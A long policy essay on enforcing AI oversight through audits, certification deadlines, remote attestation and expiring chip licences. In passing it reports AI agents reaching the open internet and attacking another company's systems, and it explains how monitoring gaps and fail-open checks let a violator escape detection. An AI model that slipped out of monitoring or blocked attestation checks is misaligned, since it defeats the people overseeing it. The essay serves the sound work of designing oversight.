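These numbers do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some probably used no such software. Others may have decided that their software did not "substantially" assist a decision because a manager looked at the results, and the law largely leaves that judgement to the employer. An employer could also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and not posted it. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, which is what the study's title refers to. If the law had required employers to declare that they used no covered tool, the first group could have been separated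 from the rest, and a false declaration would itself have been a violation.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mostly on complaints, and received only two about these tools in two years. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know exists. The state auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and operators failed to direct three quarters of them to the department. When the department reviewed the websites of 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be actual violations, but a difference that large is more likely to come from how the department conducted its review than from chance.

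The penalties are not trivial on paper. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts separately, so a year with an unaudited tool could cost

$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500.

If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that cares only about money should comply if its chance of paying the full penalty exceeds 3.7%. There were two complaints in two years, and the department missed most of what the state auditors saw, so many employers could reasonably have put their chance lower. An employer with a bad ratio had even less reason to comply, because publishing it risked a lawsuit and staying silent rarely led to a penalty. Weak enforcement therefore put the most honest employers at a disadvantage.

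Illinois is unlikely to see compliance this low, because an AI developer is much easier to find than one employer among thousands, and the state will know which developers owe it a report. It could still repeat the other mistake of giving enforcement to an agency that could not recognise a violation. The emergency management agency that receives the Illinois reports will need staff who can read a safety audit and see what is missing.

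### Voluntary access

On 29 September President Donald Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. This resembles financial audit, but the accord is not legally enforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that kept a bad audit from its board committee would break a promise, and the likely consequence would be bad publicity if someone found out.

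Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. According to NDTV Profit, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this and give independent evaluators access like an employee's. This would let outsiders see much more. An evaluator reading the internal message channels might have noticed in late May 2026, months before any annual audit, that a team had seen agents on the open internet.

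An embedded evaluator with an employee's access and no further rights can report a problem to a manager, as an employee would. OpenAI's pilot programme lets the company withhold material. The nuclear regulator posts inspectors permanently at reactor sites, but they are its own employees and report to it. To give an embedded AI evaluator equivalent independence, the contract would need at least to name a person outside the company whom the evaluator may tell without asking permission, and to bar the company from ending the arrangement while a finding is open.

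### Independence against access

Auditors who depend on a developer's goodwill for access have a reason to protect that goodwill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, which reviewed the Hugging Face attack, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that they can keep working with them. OpenAI set the scope of that review, and METR had little choice about it. METR deserves credit for a staff member saying this about the pressure in public, but some auditors may not resist it as well.

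The pressure grows with the value of the client. Let V be the future income an auditor expects from a client, r the extra chance of losing the client after a bad report, q the chance that someone exposes a falsely favourable report, and S what the auditor would then lose. On money alone, honesty pays when

qS > rV.

Suppose V is $20 million, a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, and one false report in 20 is discovered. S must then exceed $160 million, which is more than most young audit organisations could pay. An auditor who loses a frontier developer as a client also cannot easily replace it, because only a handful exist.

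The best evidence that auditors can be made to report bad findings more honestly comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors hired this way reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. For about half the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

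The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the same profession can behave quite differently when the client no longer chooses and pays the auditor. In the formula, assignment by the state cuts r to nearly zero, and repeated measurements raise q.

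The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely on tests run by AI companies or by vendors they select, and proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. In November, California's experts recommended that the state license verifiers, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verifiers would also have to give regulators unredacted findings.

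Developers have reasons beyond self-interest to want to choose their auditors. An auditor who sees model weights and unreleased research could leak them, either by accident or to a competitor that hires it the next year. An auditor the state picks from a list may also understand the systems less well than one the developer would choose, and few people can do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that make the extent of an audit explicit. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification meant to withstand deliberate deception by the developer. Publishing the level would at least stop a developer from presenting a week's review by invitation as a full audit. The developer could still shop for an agreeable auditor at the same level, so the state would need some control over who does the work.

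### Reporting against candour

A duty to report findings to the state may make clients tell their auditors less. Suppose a developer has 100 serious faults that an auditor would learn of only if the staff mentioned them. Without a duty to report, the staff mention 80 and the developer fixes half of those, so 40 faults are fixed. With a duty, suppose the developer avoids a report by fixing every fault the auditor hears about. The duty then gets more faults fixed as long as staff mention more than 40. Nobody knows the real numbers for AI, and staff might mention fewer than 40 in a company whose lawyers sit in on every interview.

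Auditors rely less on a company's candour when they can check for themselves. An auditor with access to the logs can find out that an agent reached the internet even if no engineer admits it. This is a good reason to settle access and reporting in the same law. A duty to report gives staff a reason to withhold information from auditors who have no access of their own, and a company can ignore an auditor's findings if the auditor has no duty to report them.

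Section 10A also shows how to keep some of the candour. The auditor tells management first, and if the company corrects the problem, it is usually not reported to the SEC. The section would miss most AI safety failures, since it requires an illegal act with a material effect on a company's accounts, but AI rules could still copy its sequence. An auditor might tell the developer's management and board about a serious fault the day it is found, give them five business days to fix or contest it, and then report to the state if the fault remains. Minor faults would go only into the annual report.

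Five business days is too long for some findings. If agents are already attacking another company's systems, the auditor should be able to call the state and the victim at once. The state would then need the power to act, which California does not yet have. Its experts propose that officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News, the order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes that developers should have independently verified protocols for shutting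 down their own models. Without such a protocol, a company might not know how to carry out a shutdown order.

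## How certifiers correct, suspend and withdraw

A certifier can withdraw the certificate its clients need to win customers, a sanction that most auditors lack. It must also follow up each bad finding until the client has corrected it, whereas a financial auditor may report the same weakness year after year.

### From nonconformity to withdrawal

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run some part of its work. Under the standard, a failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can amount to a major one.

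The client must analyse the cause of a nonconformity and propose a correction and a corrective action. The correction repairs the fault, for example by restoring a deleted log. The corrective action removes the cause, such as the script that deleted the log. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify both before it grants or renews the certificate. If it is minor, the certifier can accept a plan and check the result at the next audit, usually a year later.

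A certificate lasts three years. The 2015 edition of the standard sets these time limits:

| Situation | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Correcting a nonconformity | The certifier decides |
| Major nonconformity at the first certification | The certifier must verify the remedy within six months of the main audit, or repeat that audit |
| Major nonconformity at renewal | The certifier must verify the remedy before the certificate expires |
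| Surveillance audits between renewals | At least one each calendar year |
| Suspension | The certifier decides; a note says that most should not exceed six months |

The certifier should suspend a client that fails the requirements persistently or seriously, or that refuses an audit. The certificate is then temporarily invalid. *Understanding the status of your certification*, from the large British certifier BSI, says that a client that does not resolve the problem in the time allowed will lose the certificate or have its scope reduced. Certifiers differ in how strictly they limit that time. NQA's *Certification Process* gives a client that has missed its surveillance audit at most six months before cancellation. Auriga Research's *Suspension and Withdrawal Process* (2022) caps a suspension at 180 days but lets the certifier's quality manager approve a longer one, which the certifier could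 use to keep a valuable client.

A relying party can learn that a certificate is suspended without learning why. An accreditor's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021) has assessors check whether the certifier will tell anyone on request if a certificate is valid. But the certifier must keep its findings confidential unless the client consents in writing or the law requires disclosure.

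### What an AI management certificate covers

These rules also govern certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for certifiers, such as what their auditors must know about AI. To be certified, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

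The standard sets no maximum error rate for a model and no limit on its ability to hack. A developer could hold a valid certificate while its model deceives users, if it has assessed this risk and follows its own procedures for dealing with it. According to the *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017*, the certifier's contract must forbid the client to imply that the certificate covers a product or service. A company that advertises a "certified safe model" based on its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would break that contract.

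The certificate still has some value. Several of OpenAI's failures in 2026 were management failures, such as closing a case without passing on what staff had learned about the agents' message board, and auditors of management systems are trained to find that kind of fault. The client must also tell the certifier without delay about major changes to its system, so a developer that dismantles its monitoring between audits is supposed to report it.

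An auditor can record nonconformities only within the scope printed on the certificate. If that scope covers only the services a developer sells, the auditor cannot record one for an unreleased research model, however badly the developer controls it. Reducing the scope as a sanction has the same weakness. A developer whose internal testing failed could drop testing from the certificate, carry on testing as before and still show its customers a valid certificate. The sanction makes sense for a company with one bad factory, because that factory's customers can see that it has lost its certificate.

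### A conditional pass with an end date

The US Department of Defense sets rules for much of what ISO leaves to the certifier. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Level 1 consists of basic safeguards, all of which must be in place. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds more for the most sensitive work.

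A contractor at Level 2 can pass with some gaps. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, lists the conditions for this "conditional status", which include a score of at least 80% and a written plan for each gap. Each requirement is worth one, three or five points, and only one-point gaps may go into the plan, with one exception for encryption. A contractor with a more serious gap gets no status until it closes that gap. The contract rule published in the Federal Register (2025) lets a contractor win work on conditional status, but for no more than 180 days.

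Within those 180 days, the contractor must close every gap, pass a second assessment and have the result on record, or the status expires. Under the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, expiry bars the contractor from new contracts that require that status and exposes it to the usual remedies for breach on those it already has. Because expiry is automatic, nobody can delay withdrawal to spare a client.

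A senior official of the contractor must also sign an affirmation when the contractor gains the status, when it closes the last gap and once a year. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the official attests that the organisation "has implemented and will maintain" all applicable requirements. A false affirmation can create liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false claims for government money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

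The government uses the False Claims Act in cybersecurity fraud cases, and Holland & Knight count seven settlements in 2025. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million on 3 November 2026. The government alleged that from 2018 to 2024 they had claimed payment knowing that they did not meet the security requirements, and that they had submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not allege that anyone had broken into their systems.

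The settlement came almost nine years after the start of the period it covers and two years after the end, so this kind of liability cannot stop a violation in progress. It also applies only when someone claims government money. An AI developer that sells only to private customers could sign the same false statement without risk under this law, unless legislators attached a penalty to the statement itself.

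### The rules in force

From 10 November 2026, many contractors at Level 2 would have needed an assessment by an independent firm, but on 13 July the Department of Defense suspended that phase. Its chief information officer's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* allows new contracts to require only self-assessments at Level 1 or 2, and orders officials to remove requirements for outside assessment from existing contracts. An acquisition memo of 3 September made this binding, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, and the pause was still in place on 18 November.

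Contractors must still meet the security requirements, assess themselves and, as Holland & Knight confirmed in July, submit the yearly affirmation. The 180-day limit for closing gaps also applies to self-assessments, but the contractor now decides for itself whether it has closed them. Government staff will still carry out some assessments.

Cost was the main reason for the pause. Suppliers told Reuters that compliance cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that waits for an assessor were long, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. The department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The pause removes the only routine outside check and, if the two estimates are comparable, cuts the cost for a small business that needed one by about a third.

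The complaints also suggest a cheaper remedy. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* describes a congressional hearing at which the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000. He asked the department to mark sensitive information more precisely so that fewer companies would need certification, rather than lower the standard, and said the department's own reform task force had reached the same conclusion. An AI law that required a full audit of every company using a model, instead of only the few that train the most capable ones, could provoke the same backlash and lose its auditors too.

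### One finding with dates

Suppose a developer uses its most capable model in 200 internal projects. Its own rules require automated monitoring of them all, but on 1 March 2027 an auditor finds that 12 have none. Project teams had to register their projects for monitoring by hand, and some forgot.

The developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers internal use. The certifier calls the nonconformity major and allows 60 days, a period invented for this example. The last column applies CMMC's timetable to the same gap, with self-assessment, as under the current rules. The actual CMMC rules would be stricter, because the requirement to monitor systems for attacks is worth five points and so cannot be deferred to a plan of action.

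| Date | ISO/IEC 42001 | CMMC timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The certifier records a major nonconformity | The developer records the gap and takes conditional status; a senior official signs |
| 30 April | The developer must show the cause and the remedy | No deadline |
| 14 May | The certifier finds the evidence inadequate and suspends the certificate | No deadline |
| 28 August | The suspension continues | Day 180: the developer has closed the gap and the official signs again, or the status expires |
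| 14 November | After six months, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope | A developer without status still cannot win new contracts that require it |
| 1 March 2028 | Next yearly audit due at about this time | Yearly affirmation due |

A developer that does nothing keeps its CMMC status for 180 days but a valid ISO certificate for only 74. However, the ISO certifier takes 258 days to reach a final decision, and could take longer if it extends the suspension. If the certifier had graded the fault as minor, it might not have checked the repair until March 2028.

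Neither procedure requires the developer to stop using the model in the 12 projects in the meantime. Either timetable would have been far too slow to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A rule for AI would need a separate deadline, perhaps a few hours, to connect each project to the monitor or shut it down. The developer would have the longer period to remove the cause and show that the repair works.

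### What makes a closure credible

The certifier would have better evidence for closing this case if the developer sent the monitor's records from the 12 projects before and after the repair, with the dates of the change, rather than a screenshot of 200 green lights. For outside assessments, CMMC requires contractors to keep the evidence for six years and to give the assessor a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator can use the hash to detect later tampering, but not to tell whether the file was false from the start.

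The retest should show that the control works under realistic conditions. Someone who did not make the repair could run a harmless imitation of forbidden behaviour in each of the 12 projects and see whether the alert reaches the staff on call. For a fault that comes and goes, a single test says little. Suppose the monitor used to fail at random, on average once every 30 days. Even if nobody has repaired it, the chance of a week without failure is

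e^(−7/30) ≈ 79%.

After 90 days without a failure, the chance falls to 5%. A certifier should therefore keep watching for about three times the usual interval between failures before closing the case.

The developer must also look for the same fault elsewhere. If people forgot to register 12 projects, they may have forgotten others that the auditor never saw. The surest check is to compare the computing cluster's complete record of jobs that used the model with the monitor's complete record of jobs it watched. Any job that appears only in the cluster's record ran without monitoring. This check covers projects missing from the original list of 200, and the developer can repeat it every night with little effort.

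ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine whether similar nonconformities exist or could occur. CMMC is weaker on this point. Its second assessment covers only the requirements that the contractor failed the first time, according to the copy of the rule at CustomsMobile. That keeps the second assessment cheap and quick, but it can miss a repair that broke something that had passed. The department's contract rules in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* partly address this, at least for conditional status, which counts as current only if nothing about the contractor's compliance has changed since it was granted, but they rely on the contractor to notice the change.

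### Do certifiers act against clients who pay them?

A certifier that withdraws a certificate loses a paying customer and may scare off others. The same conflict of interest distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. In a similar case, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for more than a decade while PIP filled many of them with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence, which French government inspectors found in 2010.

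Figures on how often certifiers withdraw certificates, and why, are scarce. The yearly ISO Survey, the best-known source of statistics on management system certificates, counts valid certificates, so it doesn't show how many were withdrawn. Even a good count of withdrawals would be hard to interpret, because a certifier whose clients fix every fault in time would withdraw as few certificates as one that accepts any excuse for not fixing them.

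Accreditation bodies are supposed to tell the two apart by reviewing a certifier's files and sending staff to watch some of its audits. Many customers insist that certifiers be accredited, and an accreditation body can suspend or withdraw that accreditation. *Sanctions*, published by the British accreditation body UKAS, reports that UKAS imposed total suspensions on five organisations from July to September 2026, one of which was a certification body. In the same period, it withdrew accreditation from two organisations, a testing laboratory and an inspection body. UKAS expects most suspended organisations to regain accreditation within three months, or nine in exceptional cases.

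The American record is even thinner. ANAB, a US accreditation body, lists seven suspensions of management-system certifiers since October 2022, giving the reason as "voluntary" for six and "financial" for the other. The list contains no recent case in which ANAB openly punished a certifier for lenient audits, though some certifiers may have volunteered because they expected ANAB to suspend them anyway. These figures do little to weaken the objection, though they do not prove it.

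Accreditation bodies also charge the certifiers they supervise, so they have the same conflict of interest. It is weaker in the United Kingdom, where UKAS is the only national accreditation body and a certifier cannot easily take its business elsewhere. Accreditation is voluntary for most certificates, so a certifier that loses it can keep issuing unaccredited ones. An AI law that relies on ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore accept only accredited certificates.

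CMMC has a stronger safeguard because the department is both the regulator and the customer. eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities* requires the department's programme office to investigate when a report from an assessor, or from anyone who knows a contractor's security practices, casts doubt on the contractor's status. The office can send government assessors, whose result overrides the existing status. The contractor has 21 days to appeal. This safeguard still applies during the pause, though government staff can visit only a small share of contractors.

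An AI regulator could use a few such visits to measure how lenient certifiers are. Suppose certifiers report closing 100 major nonconformities in a year, and the regulator retests 30 at random. If one is still open, the certifiers are probably doing their job. If 15 are still open, roughly half of all the closures are unreliable, even if no certifier has ever withdrawn a certificate. Publishing each certifier's results would give honest certifiers an advantage, once the regulator had done enough retests to compare them fairly.

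## When a failed attestation cuts off access

A computer can refuse a connection within milliseconds if the machine at the other end cannot show that it is in a good state, whereas a certifier can take more than eight months to withdraw a certificate from a company that ignores a bad finding. The faster response is attractive for AI, where a violation can do its harm within days, but it leaves nobody time to notice a false flag before it cuts off access.

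### Evidence, appraisal and decision

Remote attestation lets one computer judge the state of another that it cannot inspect directly. In the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, it works in four steps:

1. A protected part of the device measures the software and settings of the rest. At start-up it does this in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system before starting it.
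2. The device signs the measurements with a key stored inside it. The signed measurements are the evidence.
3. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with known good values and issues a result. It trusts the key because the manufacturer vouches for the device.
4. The relying party applies its own policy to the result, and allows, limits or refuses access.

The evidence must also be fresh, or an attacker could resend yesterday's passing report from a machine that was compromised overnight. To prevent this, the verifier can send a random number that the device must include in what it signs.

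The relying party's owner decides what happens after a failed result. Birkholz and colleagues write that a bank's system "might refuse to transact" with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. They also mention reducing a machine's privileges, taking it out of service or marking it for repair, but they prescribe none of these. One cloud company could shut out a chip after a failed result while another ignored the same result for the same chip. The response is binding only if a law or contract sets the relying party's policy.

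An attestation can fail because the verifier rejects the evidence, because the relying party rejects the result, or because nobody can reach the verifier. In the last case, the failure gives no information about the device, but the relying party must still allow or refuse the request.

### Failing closed and failing open

A relying party that fails closed denies the request when a check fails or returns no result, while one that fails open allows it. A violator can get past a system that fails open just by blocking the check, but if the system fails closed, anyone who can disable the verifier can stop every honest user at once.

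Failing closed is expensive even without an attacker. A verifier that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the 10,000 chips in the data centre stop whenever the verifier is down, the operator loses about 88,000 chip-hours a year, or $175,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Every other data centre that uses the same verifier would stop at the same time, so customers could not move their work there.

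The harm from a verifier outage depends on how often the relying party needs a new result. In Birkholz and colleagues' background-check model, the relying party forwards the device's evidence to the verifier and waits for the result, so an outage has an immediate effect. In their passport model, the device obtains a result in advance and can present it repeatedly. If a result is valid for V days and the device renews it every r days, the device can always keep its access through an outage of V − r days. But a device that stops complying just after a renewal can keep using its old result for V days. If a seven-day result is renewed daily, an honest operator can keep access through a six-day outage, but a violator can also keep it for up to seven days after the violation.

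There are several options between denying and allowing everything:

| Response to a missing attestation | Honest operator in an outage | Violator who blocks the check |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | Stops | Stops |
| Refuse after a grace period | Continues if the outage is short | Continues until the period ends |
| Reduce function | Slows down | Slows down |
| Allow and record | Continues | Continues, but leaves a record |

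The last option can also apply when an attestation arrives but does not match what the relying party expected. Suppose an AI agent that makes purchases submits an attestation for a different software version from the one its owner registered. The payment system could record the mismatch and still complete the purchase. Allowing the purchase makes sense if purchases are small and reversible, or if the check is so new that nobody knows how often it is wrong. As with banks' suspicious activity reports, the record achieves little unless someone is required to review it.

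### How web certificates handle a failed check

The web's certificate system has involved these trade-offs for years. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's cryptographic key belongs to its domain name. The browser is the relying party. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the common rules.

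Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, whether a certificate authority may issue a certificate after a failed check can depend on why the check failed. Before issuing, the authority must look up a record in which the domain's owner can name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for that domain. If the lookup fails, the authority may treat the failure as permission only if the fault lies outside its own systems, it has retried at least once, and it has confirmed that the domain's records are not cryptographically signed. If the records are signed and fail validation, the authority must not issue the certificate. The check can therefore fail open only for domains with unsigned records.

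The Forum also had authorities record the results of a new check for a trial period before those results could block a certificate. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near an authority can convince it that he controls someone else's domain. To counter this, authorities have had to repeat their checks from remote locations at least 500 km apart since March 2025. For the first six months, an authority could issue a certificate even if the locations disagreed, which gave authorities time to find faults in the new check before those faults could hurt customers. Since 15 September 2025, too much disagreement has blocked the certificate.

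The rules have required four remote locations since June 2026, and they allow one of them to fail to confirm the result. If each location independently failed to confirm 2% of honest requests, blocking the certificate after a single failure would reject 7.8% of those requests. Allowing one failure would reduce that to 0.23%, and an attacker must still deceive three of the four remote locations as well as the authority's main one.

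### Twenty-four hours or five days

An authority must revoke a certificate, meaning cancel it before it expires, when certain things go wrong. According to Zurfluh (2026), in *Certificate Revocation*, the rules set two time limits:

| Time limit | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | The holder asks for revocation; the holder never authorised the certificate; someone has obtained the private key or could easily derive it; the check of who controls the domain was unreliable |
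| 24 hours if possible, five days at most | Someone misused the certificate; it contains wrong information; the authority broke the rules when issuing it |

All 15 triggers had a 24-hour revocation deadline until the CA/Browser Forum (2018) relaxed the rules. In early 2026 the Forum was discussing another change, a separate timeline for certificates that depart from the authority's own policy documents, according to CA/Browser Forum's *2026-02-26 Minutes of the Server Certificate Working Group* (2026). None of the ballots that CA/Browser Forum's *Posts by tag Ballot* lists from June to October 2026 has a title about revocation deadlines.

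DigiCert, a large certificate authority, explains that the deadlines are the same for one certificate or many thousands. In July 2024 it discovered that it had omitted a detail in its domain checks for about 83,000 certificates, which meant it had to revoke them within 24 hours. Several major customers could not replace theirs in time. Mozilla's *DigiCert*, a public record of the incident, includes a reply to DigiCert, apparently from Chrome's certificate team. The team said it had no authority to grant exceptions, because no single organisation owns the rules, and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. One customer persuaded a US court to temporarily block the revocation of its certificates, and DigiCert gave some others until the fifth day.

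Nobody could approve the delay, so DigiCert had to choose between harming its customers and breaking the rule. The US reactor regulator has a better procedure, in which a named official can approve a deviation and must publish the reasons. A rule that cuts off AI systems will eventually affect a hospital or a power company, and somebody needs the authority to delay the cutoff by a few days.

The Forum has since tried to make mass revocation less disruptive. A CA/Browser Forum (2025) rule has required certificate authorities to have a mass-revocation plan since December 2025, and Zurfluh notes that they must test it every year. He also reports advice not to use public certificates on systems that cannot replace them quickly. The equivalent for AI would be to require critical services to keep a fallback that does not depend on the same chips or verifier.

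Revoking a certificate protects users only if their browsers receive the revocation status. Browsers have often loaded a site anyway when the revocation server did not respond, because otherwise an outage would have made many honest sites unreachable. An attacker who controls the user's connection can exploit this by blocking the response. Expiry avoids this weakness because the certificate contains its end date. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) decided to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in steps from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Certificate authorities need not offer revocation for the shortest-lived certificates, according to a copy of the rule in *4.9.1.1 Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*.

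### How Entrust lost the browsers' trust

The Forum's rules bind certificate authorities only because browser makers adopt and enforce them. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, and an authority dropped from the list can hardly sell certificates for public websites.

In March 2024 Entrust, a long-established certificate authority, found that about 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. The missing link did not expose anyone to attack, but the five-day limit for revoking the certificates still applied, and Entrust at first declined to revoke them. *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates*, published by Entrust's competitor Sectigo, describes a long list of compliance failures that led to "extremely delayed revocations".

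On 27 June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Google acted after public incident reports had accumulated and it had concluded that Entrust would not change, not because of a single missed deadline.

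Google set a cut-off at the end of 11 November 2024, more than four months after the announcement, rather than remove Entrust from the list outright, which would have broken every site that used its certificates. Public logs sign a timestamp for each new certificate, and Chrome compares that timestamp with the cut-off, so an authority can't evade the ban by backdating certificates. Older Entrust certificates continued to work until they expired, in mid-December 2025 at the latest, because their maximum life was 398 days. According to DigiCert, Apple set its cut-off at 15 November and Mozilla at 30 November.

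Before the cut-off, website operators could simulate the change in a test version of Chrome, or get one more Entrust certificate to gain time. Companies that used Entrust certificates on internal networks could override Chrome's decision on their own computers.

The gradual method was safe because the old certificates were not dangerous. If someone had stolen Entrust's signing key, leaving them in place for a year would have been reckless. Customers could also switch to many other certificate authorities. Operators of AI data centres have far less choice, because a few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. A regulator could still set the same kind of cut-off date for a chip distributor that keeps poor records, by refusing to register its new deliveries while letting customers use the chips they already have.

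### Chips that need permission to keep running

Researchers have proposed AI chips that work only with a current signed licence. The licensing authority would renew the licence if the chip attests correctly, for example about its identity and location. Without a renewal, the chip would stop working when its licence expired. This would apply even to chips that have been moved out of the operator's building, which a regulator cannot stop by ordering the operator to cut the power.

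Even so, a long licence can expire too late. With a seven-day licence, the 500 chips on an undeclared job in the earlier example would stop well before reaching the strictest cap, but all 10,000 chips would cross it on the third day, before the licence expired. A one-day licence would stop them at about a third of the cap, but it would also stop an honest data centre whenever the licensing server was down for a day.

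Slowing chips down when no confirmation arrives avoids some of this conflict. Suppose a chip whose one-day licence has lapsed drops to a tenth of its normal speed. The 10,000 chips do 35% of the prohibited computation on the first day and need another 19 days for the rest. That gives the regulator time for the four-and-a-half-day response set out earlier, and an honest operator keeps enough capacity for its most important customers. A more selective version would limit only how fast chips exchange data with one another, which would slow large training runs much more than jobs that fit on a single chip.

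A location check could be one condition for renewal. No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server that asked. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. If a chip lost its licence after one slow reply, a network fault could cut off an honest operator. It would be better to repeat the check from several servers and tolerate one failure, as certificate authorities do.

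Most of this does not exist yet. No government is publicly known to require AI chips to stop working when an attestation fails.

| Status in late 2026 | Measure | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Security features in AI chips that can attest to the software they run | The relying party decides |
| In use | Licences for Nvidia software that divides a graphics chip among several virtual machines | Performance falls after 20 minutes without a licence, and further after a day |
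| Announced by Nvidia in December 2025 | Optional monitoring software that can show owners where their chips are | No automatic consequence |
| In law | US export controls, which require permission before some chips are shipped | Penalties or refusal of further exports |
| Bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 | The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips | The exporter would have to report diverted chips |
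| Proposed by researchers | Expiring licences enforced by the chip itself | The chip would stop or slow down |

The Nvidia software licences show that reduced function is practical, but they exist to collect fees, and an owner who does not need the software can use the chip without them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that some security features are already common in AI chips, but that using them to check whether a determined state is following the rules still poses unsolved technical problems. Insecure chips might need replacing. An expiring licence would therefore apply mainly to new chips at first, and millions of older chips would keep working without one.

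### Who holds the key

The strongest reason for automatic cut-off is that officials with discretion have often failed to act. US bank regulators knew about problems at most of the banks that failed after 2008, but often acted late or not at all. A chip would slow down on schedule even if its owner had influential friends or an official feared a lawsuit. A predictable cut-off would also discourage operators from betting that nobody would dare to act.

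The main objection is that a mistake by the licensing authority could also cut off access automatically. If the authority let its signing key expire or sent out a faulty licence, every chip could stop within days, including those in hospitals. The authority could limit the damage by spreading renewals over a week, so that a faulty licence would reach only a seventh of the chips on the first day and engineers might notice before it reached the rest. Operators would also need a phone number that someone answers at night and an official who can issue an emergency licence.

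Abuse is harder to prevent, because whoever holds the signing key could shut down a competitor, a critic or another country's data centres. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip the company sold there. Nvidia denied that they existed and argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile states a target. Nvidia has commercial reasons to oppose such controls, but the argument is sound, because an attacker who stole the key could do more damage than most of the violations the controls were meant to stop.

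*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore advises caution with verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suppose five parties each hold a key and any three can order a cut-off. If a thief has a 1% chance per year of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, his chance of getting at least three in a given year is about one in 100,000. If each party is unavailable a tenth of the time, at least three can still respond 99% of the time. The first figure depends heavily on independence, since five keys on the same make of device could all be stolen in the same attack.

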